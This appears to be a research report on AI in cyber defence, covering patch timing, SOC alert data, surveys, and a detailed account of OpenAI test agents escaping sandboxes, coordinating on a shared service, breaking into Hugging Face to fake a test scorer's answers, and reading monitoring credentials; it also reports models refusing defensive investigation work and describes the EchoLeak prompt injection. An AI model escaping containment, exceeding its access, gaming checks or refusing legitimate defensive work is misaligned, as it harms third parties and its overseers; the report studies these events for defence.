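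CISA responded in June with an order to US federal agencies that sets deadlines according to four risk factors. If a flaw meets all four, agencies must fix it within three days and check whether anybody has already used it. CyberScoop reports that CISA acted partly because of AI's effect on attackers' speed. The three-day limit applies to only a small group of flaws, but compared with the median of 43 days, it leaves very little time for testing.

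### What a published fix gives away

A fix protects the people who install it but can endanger those who don't. Its release shows everyone that the maker changed something, so attackers can try to work out what the flaw was, even if nobody knew about it before. According to the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Google reported in November that attackers were using language models to study security patches and find the flaws behind them.

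To limit this problem, Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, and Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details. But the median organisation in Verizon's data also takes about 45 days to fix a flaw that attackers are already using, so the details can appear while many users are still exposed. Delay also helps less if the patch itself gives an AI model most of the information needed to exploit the flaw.

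Finding a flaw can do more harm than leaving it undiscovered if attackers were unlikely to find it themselves. Suppose 1,000 companies run a program with an undiscovered flaw, and attackers have a 2 percent chance of finding it each year. Over five years the chance is about 9.6 percent, so on average 96 companies end up exposed to an attacker who knows the flaw. Now suppose a defender finds the flaw and publishes a fix, and there is a 50 percent chance that attackers work out the flaw while 200 companies still haven't installed the fix. On average, 100 companies are then exposed, slightly more than if the defender hadn't found the flaw.

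If attackers also have AI, their yearly chance of finding the flaw on their own might be 20 percent. The average number of companies exposed without a fix then rises to 672, and publishing is clearly right. AI makes patches easier to study, but it also makes leaving flaws unfixed much more dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that different searchers find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 Glasswing findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, reports that a researcher using Claude had also found the one flaw in Microsoft's November release that attackers were already using.

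Even when publishing is right overall, the losses fall on those who install fixes late or never. These are largely the trailing-edge organisations that Murphy and Stone describe.

### Patching in a hurry

Installing fixes quickly can also cause outages. In October 2026 the US authorities called for urgent updates to PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, after AI helped to find serious flaws in it. On 17 November an internal network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified messages went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA.

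The NSA said only that the network went offline during "scheduled routine maintenance". That and Clayton's statement could both be true, since agencies often install patches during scheduled maintenance. Clayton's statement is more specific, and he oversees the intelligence agencies, so the NSA case is reasonable evidence that a rush to fix flaws found by AI has disrupted an important defender.

The evidence for the other outages that month is much weaker. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration all had serious failures within a week. Microsoft traced its failure to a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, but didn't say what the fix was for. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) relays a report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA told Congress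 that the outages came from attempts to close gaps found by AI. The government and the companies say they have no evidence that the failures were linked.

McAfee also quotes the journalist Nicole Perlroth, who attributed the outages partly to the pressure of a minus-seven-day time to exploit. The pressure is real, but the figure is Mandiant's for 2025, before the new models arrived.

Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026) reports that Clayton expects more failures as companies and agencies upgrade old systems. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes former security officials who warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly raises the risk of downtime. An outage of a few hours is usually much better than a break-in, but it is harder to justify when the flaw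 was one of the many that no attacker would have used. A team with three days to act often can't tell which flaws those are.

### Old flaws and new weaknesses

Nearly all the flaws in these counts, including a 20-year-old Firefox bug, existed before anyone used an AI model to look for them. Finding them didn't make the software weaker, so the jump in Microsoft's monthly fixes doesn't mean that AI added weaknesses. Nor should every fix be counted as added strength, because fixing a flaw that no attacker could reach doesn't make anyone safer.

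AI vulnerability research also creates weaknesses, but these are fewer and harder to count. Rushed patches can cause outages, and AI-written patches can fix a flaw only partly, as some did in the test by Zhang and colleagues. An intruder could steal a list of unfixed flaws, such as Anthropic's record of about 4,100 confirmed but unreported flaws in software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic's public ledger gives only a coded fingerprint of each flaw, but the full reports must exist somewhere, including at the outside firms that review them. AI tools also have flaws of their own, and VulnCheck reports that attackers have exploited them in agents, AI gateways and software for building models.

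Whether software is becoming safer depends on how many dangerous flaws remain, which a count of fixes can't show. After Mozilla's 423 fixes, Firefox could be nearly clean or have thousands more flaws. The method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake would work here. If two independent searches find 100 and 50 flaws, and 25 of them are the same, the total is probably around 100 × 50 / 25, or 200. If only 5 are the same, it is probably around 1,000. Two searches with similar models would tend to find the same easy flaws and make the total look too small, so the comparison would work best between very different methods, such as an AI system and a team of human specialists. Mozilla and Microsoft both receive reports from many kinds of searcher, and could publish how often those reports overlap without revealing any unpatched flaws.

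## Monitoring data and surveys from organisations that use agents

Security companies' monitoring of their customers' systems shows that ordinary business agents, especially coding assistants, are setting off more and more alerts, nearly all of them false. In surveys, most security operations centres that use AI say it saves them time. There is almost no data on how often attackers manipulate defenders' own agents, or how often those agents do damage without an attacker's help.

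### A misreported attack

CrowdStrike (2026) announced in February that attackers had injected malicious prompts into legitimate generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. It didn't say that these were security tools, and its account of the attack suggests that they weren't. But VentureBeat called them "AI security tools" in its headline, and OODA Loop repeated this in *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*. If they had been security tools, this would be the best evidence yet that attackers are turning defenders' AI against them.

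The number appears to come from a single campaign described in CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). In August 2025 an unidentified attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, to a public library that programmers download code from. The malicious code used AI assistants already on the victim's computer, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing login details and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to the attack at more than 90 customers whose systems were running the code.

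The malicious code was already running when it sent its first prompt, so the attacker didn't get in through the AI. CrowdStrike doesn't say how often the assistants did what the code asked. The campaign still matters to a security operations centre because it shows that an intruder can try to use any agent already on a machine, along with the permissions its owner gave it.

CrowdStrike mentions one attack on defenders' AI, a phishing email with hidden instructions meant to confuse an AI triage system, and says such techniques have not yet worked consistently at scale. This suggests that m, the share of attackers in the break-even model who try to manipulate the agent, was low in 2025. The evidence is weak, because successful manipulation would be the hardest kind to notice.

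### False alarms from other people's agents

CrowdStrike's threat hunters investigate leads, which are pieces of suspicious activity flagged by software. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that leads triggered by AI agents had grown 2.5 times as fast as leads triggered by people. In a blog post about the same research, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote instead that agents trigger 2.5 times as many leads as people do. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026) also uses the figure to compare numbers of leads, and dates it to the first quarter of 2026.

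The two readings are very different. Suppose leads triggered by people rise from 1,000 to 1,100, or 10 percent. On the first reading, leads triggered by agents grow 2.5 times as fast, or 25 percent, perhaps from 100 to 125. On the second, agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads as people do, or 2,750. CrowdStrike's announcements don't include the counts needed to tell which reading is correct.

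Few of CrowdStrike's leads reach a customer. SecurityBrief US reports that the company handles about 14 million leads a day and sends customers around 36,000 alerts a year, or about one alert for every 142,000 leads. A large increase in leads could therefore add very little to the work of a customer's staff.

Better evidence on alerts comes from a study that found a 685 percent rise in AI-related alerts between February and June 2026. Many people will have seen it in September on The Hacker News, which republished an August article by Intezer, a company that sells AI triage. The original, Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, covers about 16.9 million alerts from an unstated number of companies. Only about 73,000 of them, or 0.43 percent, were AI-related. Fishbein sorted these into three groups (the numbers of alerts are approximate):

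| Type | Share | Alerts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | The installer for Anthropic's desktop app sets off a ransomware alarm |
| Genuine risk, but no attack | 5.8% | 4,200 | A programmer turns off an agent's requests for permission |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 | A phishing email uses an AI company's name as bait |

None of the real attacks was a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent. Most of the alerts came from programmers' agents, which download software, read stored passwords and open network connections as part of their normal work. Detection rules written before such agents existed flag these actions as the start of an intrusion.

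The growth figure is less certain than the breakdown. A 685 percent rise means alerts grew nearly eightfold, but Fishbein also writes that they grew 18-fold in six months and doesn't explain the difference. Intezer was taking on customers during the study, which would raise the count even if nothing changed for existing customers. Fishbein tried to limit such problems by calculating the 685 percent figure only from months when reporting was stable across regions.

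The extra work for people looks modest so far. Intezer's system closed 81.7 percent of the AI-related alerts automatically, passed 5.4 percent (about 3,900) to an analyst, and flagged the rest for follow-up. Fishbein doesn't say whether the system closed any of the alerts that were genuine risks.

The alerts that do reach an analyst have become harder to judge. Suspicious activity on a computer that its user didn't know about used to be good evidence that an attacker had taken control, but now the user's coding agent may have caused it. In one of Fishbein's cases, an agent that needed a single login token copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file. No attacker was involved, but an intruder who found the file would have had all the passwords.

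Fishbein's main advice is to adjust the old detection rules so that routine agent work stops raising serious alarms. This would save a lot of time, but a rule that exempts everything a coding agent does could also have missed the Nx attack. Her other suggestion, to run agents in an isolated environment, seems safer because it limits what an agent can reach and lets a SOC tell the agent's actions from the user's.

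False alarms from business agents are a drawback of AI, but they also strengthen the case for triage agents, which help overloaded teams most. This conclusion favours Intezer, whose product more than 150 companies use, according to the company's *Analysis of over 25M security alerts* (2026).

### The count of nearly 700 cases

News reports often mention nearly 700 real cases of AI systems ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving users. The count comes from *Scheming in the wild* (2026), by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. AISI funded the study, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

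The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95 percent of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then gave each of the remaining 183,420 posts a score out of 9 for evidence of scheming, which the researchers define as covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of the developer or user. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

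Of these incidents, 516 (74 percent) scored exactly 5. A 5 means that scheming or something related to it is more plausible than an ordinary mistake, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in doubt. Even an agent that openly disobeys an instruction can qualify. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. On 52 test posts, Claude agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other, but neither the model nor the reviewers could be sure that a screenshot was genuine.

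Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the study. Counts like this tend to rise when more people are looking, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the increase with the growth in posts that passed the first filter. Incidents grew 4.9-fold and those posts only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Growing use of agents might explain it. If people gave agents five times as much work in March as in October, the rate of misbehaviour per task would have stayed about the same.

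CrowdStrike found that attacks by AI-using attackers rose 89 percent in 2025. A similar objection applies to this figure, because analysts will classify more attackers as AI-using as they get better at recognising traces of AI.

Later figures don't show a steady rise either. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) gives more than 300 incidents for July, nearly double June's total. But the original study had already counted 319 in its last month. Unless the method changed, the count must have fallen sharply in the spring before it recovered. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the total for 2026 had passed 1,600 by August and that software developers had posted most of the cases.

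The true number is probably higher, because an incident is counted only if somebody notices it, recognises it as important and posts it on X. A SOC has good reasons not to post screenshots of its own agent misbehaving. The count therefore shows that agents sometimes act outside their instructions in real use, but we can't use it to estimate how often security agents do.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which has a different bias. The catalogue relies mostly on public reporting and includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, so a company that investigates and publishes its failures will look worse than one that doesn't. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

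### How SOCs use AI

Surveys collect answers directly from security teams, but the questions are often about "AI" rather than agents specifically. The largest survey here with a published sample size is by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports its results. Three vendors have also published surveys: Prophet Security (*State of AI in the SOC 2026*, Kohgadai, 2026), Darktrace (*The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026) and Strike48 (*The State of Agentic Security 2026*, 2026).

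| Survey | Who answered | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley | 444 SOC staff | Sponsors including Dataminr | 79% use AI or machine learning, 36% in a defined workflow |
| Kohgadai | 250 security leaders and practitioners | Prophet Security | 40% run AI in their SOC, 56% are evaluating or testing it |
| Darktrace | Security professionals | Darktrace | Generative AI is part of 77% of security toolsets |
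| Strike48 | 100 senior security managers | Strike48 | 84% think agents should do first-level work, 22% are ready to automate basic tasks |

Crowley's 79 percent includes machine learning, which security products used for years before they contained language models. Darktrace says that some respondents may have misidentified the kind of AI they use. Kohgadai's 40 percent is probably closest to the share of SOCs that use agents, though it too may include simpler tools. People who answer a survey about AI may also be unusually interested in it.

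Crowley's results show that 43 percent of respondents use AI outside any defined workflow, often individually and with no agreed way to check the results. Crowley thinks the biggest risk is analysts trusting output that nobody has validated. Informal use probably includes a lot of summarising, the task on which Pandey and Bhujang found their model easiest to fool.

Kohgadai gives the best figures on privilege, although they cover only about 100 respondents who already use AI. Of these, 13 percent limit it to read-only triage and 44 percent let it recommend actions that a person then carries out. Another 30 percent let it take low-risk actions by itself, and 13 percent also allow medium-risk actions. No respondent lets it act entirely without supervision. The survey's summary doesn't define "low-risk", so teams might disagree about whether it includes locking a user's account.

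Organisations oversee these agents more strictly than vendors' advertising might suggest. About 57 percent require a person to review every verdict before an alert is closed, 40 percent have senior analysts check a sample, and 5 percent have no formal process. These checks are needed because only 30 percent of users say the AI agrees with an experienced analyst at least nine times in ten, although disagreement doesn't prove that the AI is wrong. But Bono's trial showed that analysts often accept false "harmless" verdicts, so a team that reviews every verdict can still miss many of these errors.

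Neither Crowley's report nor Kohgadai's summary gives the number of SOCs that have had an incident involving their own agents. Kohgadai reports that 60 percent of respondents had ignored or never investigated an alert that later proved serious. Prophet Security sells a way to investigate more alerts, so its published results measure the problem its product is meant to solve but not the problems the product might cause. Research published under a more neutral name can also have commercial ties. Bromiley (2026), who wrote SANS's separate survey on AI, works for Prophet Security.

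### Faster investigations and faster intruders

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer they enter to another in the same organisation. A SOC that responds within that time may have only one machine to clean up. CrowdStrike found that criminals' average breakout time fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025, when the fastest took 27 seconds. Most of that fall came before 2025, so today's AI agents can't have caused it. The figures cover only intrusions that CrowdStrike saw.

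In Kohgadai's survey, an alert waits 55 minutes on average before an analyst picks it up, and a thorough investigation takes about 75 minutes. AI users say it has cut investigation time by about a third on average. A rough calculation shows why that isn't enough to beat the average intruder, and why waiting time matters so much:

| How the SOC handles the alert | Wait (minutes) | Investigation (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
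|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 55 | 75 | 130 |
| AI shortens the investigation by a third | 55 | 50 | 105 |
| AI also removes the wait | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Agent works alone, at the speed Google reports | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Only the last case takes less than 29 minutes. Real SOCs deal with urgent alerts first, so the wait for a serious one should be shorter than average. But a six-minute verdict won't stop an intruder if the agent must then wait for a person to isolate the machine. It would have to wait in the 57 percent of AI-using SOCs that allow only triage or recommendations. A SOC gets the full benefit only if it lets the agent act, which adds risk.

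Bono and colleagues found a similar 30 percent fall in closing times in incident records, which makes the reported saving of a third more believable. However, Kohgadai's figure rests on respondents' own estimates, and the current users would not include teams that tried AI and gave it up. Failed attempts are common, as 46 percent of the AI users who had tried to build their own tools had abandoned or replaced them, or had never got them into production.

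Other claims about deployed systems are weaker. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* says customers often cut investigations from hours to minutes, but it gives no comparison group. Prophet Security's *AI SOC Statistics* cites a 2025 IBM finding that organisations which used security AI extensively dealt with breaches 80 days sooner. Bigger budgets could again explain part of the difference.

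Faster investigations also haven't cleared the queue of alerts. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) reports a survey of 649 practitioners whose organisations investigated 37 percent of their daily alerts. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) notes that the Ponemon Institute ran the survey for Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security teams. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports that 63 percent of alerts went unaddressed in a survey of 1,450 professionals by another vendor, Vectra AI. Kohgadai's respondents leave only about 28 percent uninvestigated, so the surveys are probably counting different things.

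None of these totals shows whether AI helps, because they combine teams that use it with teams that don't. Kohgadai's survey included about 100 respondents with AI in their SOC and 150 without. Prophet Security could compare how many alerts each group left uninvestigated and how many of those later proved serious, but the published summary doesn't include that comparison.

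## Documented incidents

The surveys don't measure how often a security team's own AI causes harm, so the public evidence comes from individual cases. A case can show how a weakness led to damage and who could have stopped it, but not how often this happens, because many victims never notice or never publish. No collection of cases can show how many attacks agents stopped, either. When an agent isolates a laptop two minutes into an intrusion, there is little to report, and vendors choose most of the successes that become public, as Microsoft did with QNET.

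The fullest public record concerns the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried out this real break-in during a test, though OpenAI had not intended it. Hugging Face detected and investigated the intrusion largely with AI.

### A test that turned into an intrusion

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test asks an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. However, they could reach one shared internal service that fetched software packages and had internet access.

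OpenAI's technical report and its summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time an internal team notices both the messages and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff trace it to the test and let the test continue |
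| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use crashes the service. Staff discover the break-in and take the service offline |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents get back onto the internet through a different flaw |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
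| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents and then to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Of the two models involved, an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the research model's attacks and copied some private data into a public dataset.

Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept faked answers. Early accounts had said that they broke in to steal the real answers. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators,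 the agents needed only four hours to find a way of faking the answer to any task. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to beat, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the others. Others hesitated, then accepted another agent's claim that they had permission. In one exchange, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued, although no person had authorised anything. False claims of authority also misled the model in Pandey and Bhujang's log study. A SOC that lets agents hand work to one another needs to check approvals without relying on what the agents write.

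### Scale and damage

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the independent investigation that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 of their actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates about a fifth of these actions to 9 July, when the agents were still escaping from OpenAI and setting up a base elsewhere, and 44 percent to 11 July. Hugging Face estimates that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its own systems.

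The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They copied four private code repositories, collected production credentials and opened five datasets that contained solutions to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets and no harm to customer data.

The agents could have done far more damage. They had gained the ability to change some of Hugging Face's source code, but the company found no unauthorised changes. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's forensic report, noted that the agent only simulated destructive commands to the cloud systems. A criminal with the same access would have had reason to run those commands, or to plant malicious code in software that AI developers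 around the world install.

### What AI did for Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security records and separate signs of attack from everyday noise. In its first disclosure, the company credited this triage with surfacing the intrusion by connecting several signals. However, according to noze's summary of the company's later forensic report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), several security tools had detected the agents' activity, but the alerts weren't given enough priority and nobody connected them while the attack was at its height.

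Both accounts can be true if the triage made the connection late. The two worst days were a Saturday and a Sunday, and one of Hugging Face's fixes was to ensure that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The average criminal in CrowdStrike's data needed 29 minutes to move from one machine to the next, and OpenAI's agents had more than a hundred times as long. The AI may well have shortened the intrusion, since staff might otherwise have noticed even later, but the response was still slow.

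The evidence that AI helped the investigation is stronger. The attacking agents had scrambled much of the data they moved, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to unscramble the data and found the rest. A team that relied on the plain search could have left most of the stolen passwords and keys in use. This is more persuasive than the company's estimate, made without a comparison, that its own agents did days of work in hours. However, a skilled analyst could presumably have unscrambled the data too.

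Hugging Face also had unusually good evidence. According to an extract on skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed the sequence of events from logs the agents had left on a code sandbox. A careful human intruder would try to avoid leaving such logs, or would falsify them. OpenAI's agents did work on falsifying records of their actions, but they aimed this at the test's scorer.

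The headline of *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) credits GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), with containing the attack. According to Hugging Face, the model analysed the logs, and the security team ended the attack by cutting off network access. The team used GLM-5.2 only because Anthropic's models refused much of the work, but running it on Hugging Face's own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to an outside company. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders more use of its models' hacking capabilities and is most useful to those who have access before an attack.

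Even with AI, part of Hugging Face's recovery was slow. The agents had scattered pieces of code from hacking tests across its systems, and staff struggled to tell these from genuine malicious software. When in doubt, they rebuilt the machine, and they ended up rebuilding about a third of the company's infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. Of the three measures that Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists as having worked, only using AI to reconstruct the timeline needs a language model. The other two were replacing credentials in bulk and having infrastructure that staff could replace instead of repair.

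### The warnings at OpenAI

The alert on 27 June was for agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service to pass messages and move around the network. They advised that there was no need to stop, presumably because a hacking test could be expected to set off such an alert. But that explanation would have fitted an escape equally well. Fishbein found a milder version of this problem with employees' coding agents. Once a team knows of a harmless source for an alert, it can close the alert without checking whether the source is still harmless.

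OpenAI also failed to connect what different employees knew. An internal team had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The leaders who handled the crash on 5 July didn't know how the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. They fixed the flaw they had found, removed the shared credential from new work and allowed testing to resume two days later.

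In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the later timeline, the alert that led OpenAI to its agents came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. On 17 July, OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

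The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to learn what the defenders can see, or to interfere with it. Attackers can therefore exploit the monitoring that defenders depend on, so it needs protection separate from that of the systems it watches.

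Outsiders have checked only part of this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined. The decisions in May and June fall outside that period, so the record of the missed warnings is OpenAI's own, with some validation by CrowdStrike and other advisers it hired. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, treats the case as mainly a failure of monitoring and governance. IANS's experts add that OpenAI's report leaves open what standards the rest of the industry should adopt.

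### How much of it was AI?

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that a security engineer should find the incident rather boring. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but gave them all access to a shared component with a network connection. Horatau writes that engineers have known for about 30 years that sandboxes fail, and that they design the surroundings to limit the damage. OpenAI put a model trained to find and exploit flaws into an environment that wasn't built for hostile code.

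noze judges that ordinary mistakes did more than any newly discovered flaw to turn a limited compromise into a serious one. OpenAI had deliberately given many of its workloads the same credential for the package service. Hugging Face users had left working credentials on the public internet. At Hugging Face, a single shared account had administrator rights over several groups of servers because someone had set it up incorrectly. A compromised machine could also read the keys for issuing new credentials and for joining the company's private network.

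But the agents also found and combined several previously unknown flaws in both companies' systems. That takes skill, and better routine security maintenance would not have revealed the flaws. In a post-mortem reviewed by hundreds of security chiefs, the Cloud Security Alliance also maintains that basic precautions alone can't stop autonomous agents.

Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*, from a threat intelligence company, puts the emphasis on the cost of failure. Most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing, and it hardly mattered, because the next attempt could start at once. Suppose a human intruder needed five minutes for each action, including the time to think about it. The same campaign would take almost 1,500 hours, or about 37 working weeks. Few attackers would spend that on one company when most of the work leads nowhere. (Many of the actions were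 probably trivial commands that a person would type in seconds, so the real saving may be smaller.)

The agents got as far as they did because of ordinary mistakes. They found all those mistakes within a few days because they were AI, which is also why the attack happened at all, since no person wanted it. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", which seems right. A badly configured account that might have gone unnoticed for another five years is now much more likely to meet an attacker patient enough to find it. In the break-even model this lowers h, the share of intrusions that unaided staff catch, which strengthens the case for using agents in defence, provided that those agents can keep up with the attackers.

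### Would the usual safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI replied that the models were running without the protections its customers get. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software used in its products cut this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran records of the attack through its "auto-review" system, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

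These results are encouraging but weaker than they sound. OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to spot exactly this behaviour after studying the incident, so the monitor was in effect tested on a case it had been prepared for. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June. OpenAI adds that its misuse filters would have flagged the agents' answers in ExploitGym as unsafe, but the test consists of hacking, so the filters would presumably have flagged agents that followed the rules too.

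Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when agents share what they find. Applied evenly, it would still have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. One agent found the exposed credentials and devised the first way in, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. But seven agents among thousands might never have found one another, so the reduction could have prevented the attack.

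Security teams face a further difficulty because their work often requires weaker safety filters. The filters that might have stopped OpenAI's agents are similar to the ones that blocked Hugging Face's investigators. OpenAI now recommends that organisations continuously run AI agents that attack their own systems to find weaknesses. A company that follows this advice will be running a skilled hacking agent, with some of its refusals removed, inside its own network. Those conditions are closer to OpenAI's test than to an ordinary customer's use. The advice may still be good, since AISI's results suggest that such testing is cheap, and finding the badly configured account at Hugging Face in June would have been very valuable. But a company needs to contain the agent at least as carefully as OpenAI should have contained its own.

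Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release.

### OpenAI's pauses and what changed

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran its agents' sandboxes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It locked away the research model that had led the attack, and added more restrictions in August after tests of its Astra model.

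OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the test continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. Of OpenAI's changes, this small one is the most useful to other security teams. Pausing for a false alarm wastes some computing, which is a minor loss for a research company, but a hospital or an airline would find it much harder to pause its systems on the same rule.

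In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Some other research was slowly resuming under the new controls, and some still needed further upgrades. OpenAI says this work has delayed its frontier research at significant cost.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing for building cyber defences. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. It is still unsettled who pays when an agent under test breaks into a third party's systems.

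### Other cases, by what they exposed

Smaller cases each isolate one dependency more clearly. In several of them, nobody had to fool a language model.

| Case | Kind | Did the attack manipulate an AI model? | Exposed dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Demonstration by researchers | Yes | An assistant that reads email and company files |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Real attack | No sign of it | Access to customers' records, held by a supplier |
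| Cline, February 2026 | Demonstration, then a real attack | Yes in the demonstration, probably in the attack | An agent that sorts bug reports |
| An AI code reviewer, February 2026 | Real attack that failed | The attacker tried | A reviewer that reads outsiders' changes |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Real attack | No | A security scanner with access to credentials |

Researchers at Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it might read that email along with internal files and send information from those files to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

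The attack required only that Copilot have access to private information, exposure to a stranger's text and some way to send data out, even if it had no permission to change anything. A phishing triage agent has the first two by design. Its owner can still remove the third by blocking the agent from contacting any outside addresses except the few it needs, which is one of the more practical protections for a SOC. Because Microsoft runs Copilot centrally, it could protect every customer at once, without waiting 43 days for each of them to install a fix.

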